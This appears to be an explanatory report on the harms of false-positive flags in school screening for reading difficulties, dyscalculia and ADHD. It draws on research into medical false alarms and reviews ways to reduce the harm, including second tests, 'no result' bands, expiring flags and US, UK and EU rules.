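The blood test is easy to defend, though a reading screen with the same record would look hopeless. By the rule for choosing a cut-off, the test is worthwhile if a correct positive result does more than 17 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. Early hormone treatment can prevent lifelong disability, so the benefit is probably many times greater than that. Positive results from other newborn tests are more often correct. In the UK, the share that are correct ranges from 50% for some metabolic disorders to 95% for sickle cell disease, according to Chudleigh and Holder (2024), in *Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Newborn Screening Results*.

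False alarms distress parents. In Guangxi, 258 parents of wrongly flagged babies and 1,040 parents of babies with normal results filled in a 36-question stress index when their babies were about six weeks old. The normal range is 55 to 85. Mothers of wrongly flagged babies averaged 73.7, compared with 61.9 for the other mothers, and fathers averaged 71.8, compared with 63.3. Eleven mothers in the false-alarm group scored above 85, the level at which the researchers offered psychological help. Nobody in the comparison group scored that high.

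A year later, the average for mothers in the false-alarm group had fallen to 63.4, close to where the other mothers had started, but only 147 of the 258 parents were still answering. The researchers did not retest the comparison group, so some of the fall may be typical of parents as their babies get older.

In Beijing, the stress seemed to last longer. Tu, He and colleagues (2012), in *Psychological Effects of False-Positive Results in Expanded Newborn Screening in China*, interviewed parents more than six months after doctors had ruled out a metabolic disorder. Mothers of wrongly flagged babies averaged 75.5 on the same index, compared with 60.7 for other mothers, and 39% of them worried about their child's future development, compared with 10% of the other mothers. But some of the gap probably has other causes, because the wrongly flagged families were poorer and less educated, their children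 were nearly twice as old at the interview, and fewer than half of the invited families took part.

The 24 studies that Chudleigh and Holder reviewed had mixed results on whether such effects last. French parents whose baby had a false alarm for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease of the lungs and digestion, had ordinary stress levels three months later. Canadian parents who had the same false alarm were no more anxious than other parents two months after the birth or a year later. But two American studies of metabolic disorders found that mothers still had raised stress levels after six months. In the Netherlands, parents reported more negative emotions four months after a false alarm, though they did not see their child as more vulnerable or less healthy than other parents did.

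Most of the reassuring findings concern cystic fibrosis, and many of the worrying ones concern metabolic disorders. This may be because a sweat test usually settles whether a baby has cystic fibrosis. In one American study, 94% of parents understood after a negative sweat test that their child did not have the disease. Parents may find it harder to understand what it means for their baby not to have a metabolic disorder they had never heard of.

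### Anxious parents or frailer babies

If a false alarm makes parents see a healthy child as fragile, they may take the child to the doctor more often. Paediatricians call this pattern vulnerable child syndrome. In *The health system impact of false positive newborn screening results for medium-chain acyl-CoA dehydrogenase deficiency*, Karaceper and colleagues (2016) looked for it in Ontario's health records. They found 43 babies whom a screen had wrongly flagged for this disorder, which prevents the body from turning certain fats into energy. In their first year, these babies saw doctors 1.42 times as often as babies with normal results and had 2.32 times as many hospital stays. The differences disappeared after the first year.

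The parents' worry could explain these figures, but so could the babies' health. Babies born early or unwell can have unusual blood chemistry, which can set off a false alarm, and they also need more medical care. Their hospital stays would then result from their poor health, not from the false alarm. Karaceper and colleagues accept that this kind of shared cause, called confounding, may account for some or all of what they found.

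The larger ratio for hospital stays is a hint in that direction, because an anxious mother can book a doctor's appointment, but a doctor has to agree that a baby needs a hospital bed. Another hint comes from an American study that Chudleigh and Holder describe. Premature babies with a false alarm had more urgent outpatient visits than those without one, but among babies born at term there was no difference. If alarming news were the main cause, it should have sent parents of full-term babies to the doctor too. Parents of premature babies may be easier to alarm, though, so the study does not rule out worry as a cause.

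In the Dutch study, parents reported more hospital admissions five weeks after the false alarm but not after four months, which also fits the frailty explanation. The Beijing study is evidence against it. That study excluded very premature and underweight babies, yet the wrongly flagged ones still averaged 0.27 hospital stays in their first six months, compared with 0.09 for the others. However, those averages represent only about 13 stays and four stays, and the groups also differed in income and education.

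The same confounding would affect a comparison of schoolchildren. A child whom a reading screen flags by mistake often has a minor weakness, such as limited English or poor concentration, that would lower the child's later marks even if nobody saw the flag.

### What parents understood

Parents who knew why the hospital wanted to see their baby again were less distressed. In Beijing, mothers who could give the correct reason for the repeat test averaged 68.3 on the stress index, compared with 77.2 for those who could not. In Guangxi, the averages were 70.7 for parents who had understood the phone call recalling their baby and 73.9 for the rest. Nearly half of the Guangxi parents remembered only that they had to bring the baby in, even though a trained paediatrician had explained the result on the phone.

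Calmer people may take in more of what a doctor tells them, so the explanation may have reduced stress less than these gaps suggest. It also did not remove the stress, since in both studies parents who understood still scored about eight points higher than parents of babies with normal results.

### Adults who hear that they may be ill

Adults can report their own distress, and researchers have followed some of them for years after a false alarm. *Systematic Review of the Psychological Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammograms* (Bond et al., 2013) combined British studies of women who had a false alarm in breast screening. Some were still distressed about breast cancer up to three years later. Women who had needed a biopsy were about twice as likely to be distressed as women with a normal result (relative risk 2.07). The relative risk was 1.82 for women who were asked to come back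 early for another mammogram and so left without a final answer. It was 1.28 for those who had needed only another X-ray, an increase that could be due to chance.

False alarms for other cancers mostly cause short-lived distress, according to *Clinical Preventive Medicine* (2000), an overview in *The Journal of Family Practice*. Men tested for prostate cancer had high levels of a stress hormone at the examination, but the levels returned to normal once they had their results, even if the results were bad. Women with an abnormal smear test still worried about cancer and slept badly three months later. These effects were strongest among women who had not gone for follow-up, perhaps because they still did not know whether anything was wrong, or because the most frightened women stayed away.

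In *Quantifying the psychological and behavioural consequences of a diagnostic label*, Sims, Michaleff and colleagues (2023) found 16 studies that compared people before and after screening for conditions other than cancer. Just after the results, anxiety had changed by about 7 points more, on the 20-to-80 scale, in people who received a label than in those who did not. Anxiety usually returned to the normal range within months. Only three studies measured it for longer, and the result depended on the statistical method, so a small lasting effect is possible.

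A study of Canadian steelworkers found that a label can also change what people do. In *Increased Absenteeism from Work after Detection and Labeling of Hypertensive Patients*, Haynes and colleagues (1978) tested the workers' blood pressure and sent those with high readings to a doctor. Absence among the men with high blood pressure then rose by 5.2 days a year, or 80%, while absence across the workforce rose by 9%. The increase was linked to learning of the condition for the first time, and among these men it did not depend on whether they started treatment or whether their blood pressure fell.

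High blood pressure rarely causes symptoms, so these men probably felt no worse than before, and the result is close to a pure label effect. However, the men were labelled correctly, so this was not a false alarm. The result may also be unusual, because across the studies of absence that Sims and colleagues found, people did not take significantly more time off in the year after screening than in the year before.

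### The criteria for a screening programme

Because screening can harm healthy people, health authorities ask for more than an accurate test before they approve a programme. Most start from the ten conditions in Wilson and Jungner's *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), a World Health Organization report. The table applies each condition to the school screening of young children.

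| Condition | Dyslexia | Dyscalculia | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is important | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An accepted treatment exists | Yes, intensive reading lessons | Partly, with less research behind it | Yes after diagnosis, less clearly after a flag |
| Services for diagnosis and treatment are available | Often not | Rarely | Often not |
| There is a recognisable early stage | Yes, trouble with letters and sounds | Probably, trouble with small quantities | Hard to tell from ordinary restlessness |
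| A suitable test exists | Partly | Partly | No |
| People accept the test | Mostly | Probably | Unclear |
| Experts understand how the condition develops | Partly | Poorly | Partly |
| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | Disputed | Disputed | Only after diagnosis |
| The cost is reasonable for the benefit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Testing continues over time | Yes, in many US states | Rarely | Rarely |

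Of the three conditions, dyslexia best meets the criteria for screening, and none is ruled out because it is incurable. According to Sébert, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychosocial issues of neonatal screening in the context of its major expansion*, the World Health Organization widened its criteria for newborn screening in 2008 to include diseases that treatment can ease but not cure. By the same reasoning, lessons that help a child read better would count as treatment.

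A programme also works better when the problem is common among the people tested and the test distinguishes well between affected and unaffected people. *ECG Screening for Disorders That Cause SCD in Asymptomatic Children*, an analysis of heart tests to prevent sudden cardiac death, lists both among its conditions. The first is much easier for schools to meet, since dyslexia is over 100 times as common as congenital hypothyroidism is among babies in Guangxi. But the Guangxi blood test wrongly flags about 1% of healthy babies, while even a good reading screen wrongly flags about 20% of unaffected children. If the imaginary reading screen of 1,000 children were as specific as the blood test, it would wrongly flag nine children instead of 180.

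Existing programmes fall furthest short on the condition about services. According to estimates in the MIT survey, only about half of the children who qualified for help got it properly, and few of the English children with many ADHD symptoms had seen a specialist by age ten. Wilson and Jungner would have wanted these services in place before screening began, but many states required the tests and left schools to find the teachers.

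Schools could meet the condition on whom to treat without agreeing on what dyslexia is. Tennessee, for example, offers extra lessons to every child who scores below a set percentile in reading.

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the British governments, is stricter. It wants evidence from high-quality randomised trials that a screening programme reduces illness or death, and it requires the benefits to outweigh harms such as false positives, false reassurance and unnecessary treatment. The trials have to test the whole programme, because an effective treatment is of little use if most of the people flagged never get it.

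For ADHD, the English school trial comes closest to such a test, and it found no benefit. For dyslexia and dyscalculia, there seems to be no comparable trial, and the studies of extra reading lessons had mixed results. On this evidence, screening for any of the three would fail the committee's test.

In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that assesses screening for American doctors, reviewed tests for speech and language delay in children aged five or younger whose parents had no concerns. It found too little evidence to recommend for or against the tests.

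The criteria for medical screening are strict because a doctor who offers it approaches healthy people who never asked for help. Schools can fairly object that their position is different, since a teacher is already responsible for teaching every child in the class to read. Teachers have always tested children and given more practice to those who did badly, without anyone asking for a randomised trial first. This is a good defence of a short test that leads to ten more minutes of phonics, but a weaker defence of a letter telling parents their child may have a disorder, because the school is then doing much the same as a screening clinic.

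### The limits of the comparison

The medical studies describe short-lived alarms. In Guangxi, parents brought their baby back less than four days after the phone call, on average, and had the answer within 24 hours. Schools have no equivalent of that second blood test. A specialist's evaluation can be much more conclusive than a flag, but most flagged children never have one. Even a specialist may have to wait and see how a five-year-old who has barely begun to read responds to teaching.

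A child's later reading does not always show whether the flag was correct. A baby's thyroid either works or doesn't, more or less, but reading ability varies by degree, so the parents of a flagged girl who reads slightly below average at eight may still be unsure whether the flag was right.

The closest medical parallels are therefore people who leave a clinic without a clear answer. Some babies get an inconclusive result for cystic fibrosis, and a proportion of them later develop the disease, so doctors cannot tell parents to disregard the result. In breast screening, *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (Miglioretti and colleagues, 2024) found that about 77% of American women with a normal mammogram came back for their next routine screen. The figure was 67% among women whose false alarm had led to a biopsy recommendation, and only 61% among those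 advised to return for a check in a few months. Months of uncertainty may have discouraged women more than a biopsy recommendation did, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A school flag is also less alarming than a medical one because a letter about reading does not raise the possibility of death or serious disability, as a call about a newborn does. Parents of a five-year-old can weigh one score against years of experience of a bright or curious child, whereas parents of a week-old baby have almost nothing else to go on. The first shock should therefore be smaller, so the gap of about 12 to 15 points between the two groups of Chinese mothers probably overstates the effect of a school letter.

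Unlike newborns, schoolchildren can see which group they are in, and medical research offers little evidence on how that affects them. Most of the 77 publications that Sébert and colleagues reviewed deal with parents in the first years after an abnormal result, and few consider the patients' own point of view.

A false alarm also changes a schoolchild's daily life, which it usually doesn't do for a baby, who just has another blood test. The schoolchild may spend months in a different reading group, which can do good or harm whether or not the flag was right.

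Medical research is most useful for showing how long worry lasts when a test can end it. In most of those studies, worry fades within a year. In the Ontario preschool trial, no test could end the parents' worry, and the follow-up programme left them more worried even after three school years.

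## What reduces the harm of a wrong flag

In medicine, a second, more accurate test usually resolves a false alarm. Schools have no test that conclusive, but they can check a flag before acting on it, limit its consequences and let it expire. Few researchers have tested these safeguards in schools, so much of the case for them rests on calculations and on evidence from clinics.

### A second test for flagged children

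In the imaginary screen of 1,000 children, the first test flags 270, of whom 90 have the problem and 180 do not. Suppose the school gives these 270 a second test with a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, and the two tests' errors are independent, so the second test is no more likely than usual to be wrong about a child whom the first one misjudged. The second test would flag about 76 of the 90 children who have the problem and 27 of the 180 who do not. The share of flags that are right would rise from 33% to 74%.

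The second test also wrongly clears about 14 affected children, so the number missed rises from 10 to about 24. Making the first test's cut-off strict enough to leave the same 27 wrong flags would miss 40 children. The second test does better because it adds information to the score the school already has.

The second test prevents 153 wrong flags but also about 14 correct ones, so it is worthwhile if a correct flag does less than about 11 times as much good as a wrong flag does harm. If a flag means a few minutes of extra phonics, and the benefit is 20 times the harm, as in the earlier example, the second test is not worthwhile. It probably is if a flag means telling parents that their child may have dyslexia.

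A child whom the second test clears still has about an 8% chance of having the problem, close to the 10% average. A school could therefore start the phonics after the first flag and save the second test for decisions about more serious steps, such as a referral. If the second test takes 20 minutes, giving it to 270 children takes 90 hours of staff time, some of which would otherwise go to teaching.

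Bakhti and colleagues similarly recommend a highly sensitive test first, followed by more specific ones. Only three of the 16 school studies they reviewed tested children in stages.

### When the second test repeats the first one's mistakes

Real second tests do worse than this because their errors overlap with the first test's. A child who speaks little English, or who freezes when an unfamiliar adult asks questions, will probably do badly on both. The table compares independent errors with the worst case, in which the second test repeats as many of the first test's errors as its accuracy allows.

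| Method | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed children | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 90 | 180 | 10 | 33% |
| First test with a very strict cut-off | 60 | 27 | 40 | 69% |
| Second test, independent errors | 76 | 27 | 24 | 74% |
| Second test, errors overlap fully | 85 | 135 | 15 | 39% |

With full overlap, 270 extra tests barely improve the flags. Most pairs of school tests probably fall somewhere between the last two rows.

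In the 2022–23 school year, 133 New York City schools gave a second test to about 1,500 pupils who had done badly on the ordinary reading test, according to Chalkbeat, a news site that covers schools. It flagged 95% of the roughly 1,000 elementary pupils as at risk of dyslexia, and about 80% of the older ones. In the imaginary school, an independent second test would flag only 38% of the children who took it. Even if all 1,000 elementary pupils had dyslexia, a test with 85% sensitivity would have flagged only about 850 of them, not 950.

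The schools may have chosen pupils so carefully that nearly every flag was right. The pupils flagged twice made up only about 2% of the 63,000 at those schools, so they were probably very weak readers. Or the second test may have measured much the same thing as the first. From 2nd grade it tested reading aloud, which any child who had just done badly on a general reading test would find hard. Without individual assessments to compare with the flags, we can't tell the two explanations apart, but either way the schools learned little from the second test. Adrea Truckenmiller, who studies literacy screening at Michigan State University, told Chalkbeat that teachers needed to know what to teach the next day, and that the second test did not give them that information.

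The city limited how much depended on the second test. Children the test flagged were supposed to get four reading sessions a week of 30 to 45 minutes each, and struggling readers it cleared could still get three 30-minute sessions a week.

A second check helps more if it is a different kind of check from the first, as the kindergarten teacher's rating was in Ontario. A test in the child's home language, or a few weeks of good teaching followed by another assessment, should also be less likely to be wrong about the same children as a ten-minute test in English.

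### Tools that can withhold an answer

Most screening tools place every child above or below a cut-off. Some medical software can instead return no result when the evidence is unclear. Canvas Dx, for example, was authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2021 as an aid to diagnosing autism in children aged 18 months to six years. Its machine-learning model combines a parent's questionnaire, two home videos and a clinician's questionnaire, and returns "positive", "negative" or "indeterminate".

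The share of indeterminate results varies widely. In the trial behind the authorisation, 68% of 425 children got no answer, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Among the rest, 81% of the positive results and 98% of the negative ones were correct. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorised products, reports that 37% of 254 children got no answer in routine use. In a Missouri study of 80 children, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI device shortens autism diagnosis time*, 48% got no answer and the rest all got correct ones.

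These accuracy figures leave out the children without a result. Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026), in *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, report on 28 children at a hospital clinic in Washington, DC, six of whom got no result. Among the other 22, the software identified 16 of 17 autistic children (94%) and correctly ruled out autism in four of the five who were not autistic (80%). Counting all 28, it identified 16 of 19 autistic children (84%) and correctly ruled out autism in four of the other nine (44%). The sample is too small for precise estimates, but a school comparing two tools would need to know whether each maker had counted the children without a result.

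Suppose the imaginary reading screen also has a "no result" band, so the school flags only children below the very strict cut-off and clears only those above the lenient one.

| Result | Have the problem | Do not have it | Chance of having the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 27 | 69% |
| No result | 35 | 261 | 12% |
| Cleared | 5 | 612 | 0.8% |

The 296 children in the middle have a 12% chance of having the problem, close to the 10% average before testing, so "no result" accurately describes what the school has learned about them.

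The band helps only if the school responds differently to these children, such as by testing them again after a term of teaching. If teachers treat "no result" as a flag, the school is back to the lenient cut-off, with 288 wrong flags. If they treat it as an all-clear, the school misses 40 children.

Splitting indeterminate results into finer categories can also recreate the effect of a flag. Canvas Dx sorts these results into low, moderate and high, and a parent may well mistake "high" for a diagnosis. In the data the company used to set these categories, specialists diagnosed autism in only 35% of the "high" group, according to Resnik and colleagues. An indeterminate result does not rule out a developmental disorder either. In the trial, specialists found at least one in 91% of the children who received that result, though every child was enrolled because an adult was already worried.

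An accurate tool may still not benefit anyone. *Digital Health Technologies*, a policy from the insurer BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina, classes Canvas Dx as unproven because no study has directly shown that it is clinically useful.

### Extra teaching without a named condition

A school can also offer help based on a skill score without naming a condition. A teacher would learn, for example, that a girl knows nine letter sounds when most of her classmates know 20, and which sounds to practise, but would not be told that she is "at risk of dyslexia". Dyslexic Advantage, a US advocacy group, complains that quick screens give a pass-or-fail result without explaining why a child finds reading hard.

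New York's pilot programme partly took this approach. Youth Today's *New York lags in helping struggling readers* (2022) reports that Jason Bourges, who led the city's literacy work, believed early help could reach many children without a diagnosis or a special education classification. Under the plan the City of New York (2022) announced, schools would step in when both the screening result and the child's classwork showed too little progress, so a wrong flag would carry less weight.

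P.S. 125, an elementary school in Harlem, teaches its extra reading groups inside the regular classroom for about four weeks at a time. Its principal, Yael Leopold, told Chalkbeat that this keeps children from feeling singled out. She was describing her own school, and children may still notice the groups, since even 1st graders notice when teachers treat weak readers differently. The four-week limit is probably the stronger protection, because a child placed in a group by mistake spends about a month there instead of half a year.

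Dropping the name removes only the harm caused by the name. It does nothing about unsuitable lessons, the most likely cause of the loss among 1st graders in the US evaluation of tiered support. A vague description also protects correctly flagged children less from blame and gives them no legal right to special education. For a child whose difficulties last, help without a category is therefore better as a first step than as a permanent arrangement.

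### What teachers and parents read

If a school reports a flag, it can state the chance that the flag is wrong. For the imaginary screen, a letter might read, "About one in three children with this result has a reading difficulty. We cannot tell from the test which children do." This wording is shorter than most explanations of sensitivity and corrects the most likely misunderstanding, that a flagged child must have a reading difficulty.

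A class report that lists what each flagged child can and cannot do should do less harm than a column of red marks, though the evidence for this is indirect. Parents who understood a false alarm in newborn screening were less distressed, and labels had less effect on adults who also read a description of the child.

The chance that a flag is correct differs between schools and between children. ROAR's word test, for example, wrongly flagged unaffected English learners about twice as often as unaffected 2nd graders overall. If 10% of the children in each group had a problem, 31% of the test's flags would be correct among 2nd graders overall and 18% among English learners. A school that gave families in both groups the same figure would mislead one group. To calculate its own figures, a school has to find out which of the children it flagged turned out to have a problem.

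Teachers who know that most flags are wrong may start to ignore the right ones. The wording of a flag can limit this by including the next step, such as four weeks in a phonics group and then another test, along with the odds that the flag is right.

### Retesting and expiry

A five-year-old's risk status can change within months. In the US evaluation, about half of the 1st graders in Tier 2 had changed tier by winter. In the English ADHD trial, two sets of teachers' ratings made 18 months apart had a correlation of 0.64. If ratings follow a bell curve, only about 43% of the children in the top 11% the first time would still be there the second time. Part of that change comes from teachers disagreeing with one another, but whatever the cause, the old flag is a poor guide to how the next teacher will rate the child.

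Many schools already retest. New York planned to repeat its first-stage reading test three times a year from kindergarten to 10th grade, according to K-12 Dive. But each round adds wrong flags. A school can avoid this by requiring two low scores, some months apart, before it treats a child as at risk. A second low score is also better evidence of dyslexia, which by definition persists despite good teaching. Waiting for the second score delays the flag, so the school would have to start the extra phonics after the first low score.

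A flag can stay in a child's record after the evidence for it is out of date. A kindergarten test measures what a child can do on one morning, and two years later the score adds almost nothing to what a new teacher could learn by listening to her read. Yet the teacher may see the flag before meeting her, when it has the most influence.

Schools could let each flag expire on a set date, such as the end of the school year, and renew it only after a new test. They should keep the dated scores after the flag expires, because a specialist who later assesses the child needs to see whether the difficulty lasted. This costs little beyond a change to the software, though nobody seems to have tested whether it changes what teachers expect of the child.

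### US special education and records law

US law protects a child much better during an evaluation than during screening. The federal Individuals with Disabilities Education Act requires a school to get a parent's written consent before it first evaluates a child for a disability. The school must use more than one measure, choose tests that are valid for the purpose, and give them in the child's own language where feasible. It may not find a disability if the main cause of the child's difficulty is poor reading instruction or limited English. Parents who disagree with the result can ask for an independent evaluation at public expense.

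These rules address many causes of wrong flags, but the law does not treat screening to decide how to teach a child as an evaluation. A school can therefore flag a child on one score, in English, without consent. The law sets no maximum error rate for screening or evaluation.

Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, parents can see their child's school record within 45 days of asking, and can ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing and, if they lose, add a statement to the record. The act does not require schools to tell parents about a new flag or delete an old one, and staff with a legitimate educational reason can read a flag without the parents' permission. Parents may also struggle to prove that a wrong flag is inaccurate, since the child did score below the cut-off.

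State laws fill some of these gaps. But even California, which requires schools to explain the result to parents, does not require them to say how often such flags are wrong.

### Medical-device approval and NICE

In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell software as an aid to diagnosing ADHD or autism. For most such products, the company has to show that the software is about as safe and effective as a similar product already on sale, but the software doesn't have to beat a fixed error rate. According to Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, the published summary of the Canvas Dx clearance gives the product's sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and how often it gives a definite answer, which is more than many school tools publish. But the 2025 clearance relied on an earlier trial, and Innolitics reports that its terms allow the company to retrain the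 model and adjust its thresholds later. The published figures may therefore not describe the current version.

The FDA authorized Canvas Dx for children whom a parent or clinician is already worried about, so testing a whole class would fall outside that authorization. Companies generally sell reading screens as educational tests, which do not go through the FDA.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which tests to use. NICE's *Digital technologies for assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)* (2024) accepts QbTest for people aged six to 17, but only as part of a full assessment by a health professional. NICE's committee said it was inappropriate to use such tests on their own, after clinical experts warned that services might use them to decide who needed further assessment. Screening tests are used to make that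 decision, so the guidance does not support using QbTest to screen children in schools.

The recommendation to use QbTest is based mainly on faster diagnostic decisions. In a randomised trial at ten UK sites, clinicians who saw QbTest results reached a decision within six months for more children and ruled out ADHD in more cases. Specificity was low with or without the test, and the committee could not tell how the test affected accuracy. The committee accepted this uncertainty because a clinician makes the final decision, but a flagged five-year-old does not have that protection.

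NICE sets no limit on errors. It stresses that clinicians should explain the test's purpose and results, after some families in the studies said nobody had done so properly. The test costs £31.20 per pupil before tax, or £31,200 for a school of 1,000.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating school flags directly. It treats several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including software that assesses the appropriate level of education for a pupil. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give two examples close to screening. One tool sorts pupils with special educational needs into programmes and recommends how much support each should get. The other recommends extra reading and writing help for a pupil with dyslexia. Teachers can overrule both tools, but the Commission still counts them as high-risk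 because they could misclassify pupils and damage their learning.

The draft leaves out software that gives continuous feedback, such as programs that track pupils' progress for teachers, or a learning companion that adapts lessons for a pupil with dyslexia or ADHD. A reading screen could count as feedback if it lists the letter sounds a child knows, or as an assessment of level if it marks the child "at risk" and recommends a tier of support. A company therefore has a reason to describe its flags as feedback. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

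*The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* (Limante, 2026) explains that makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep logs, allow human oversight and meet a standard of accuracy. The Act requires them to state the system's accuracy in its instructions but sets no minimum, so a tool whose flags are mostly wrong could comply if its maker disclosed this. Schools must train their staff and may have to inform the people affected. For a kindergartner, this would presumably mean telling the parents that the school uses an AI system, but it would be much more useful to them to know how likely the flag is to be wrong.

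None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone education systems, according to the National Law Review. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Act will still not cover paper tests or simple counts of right answers, even if they wrongly flag many children.
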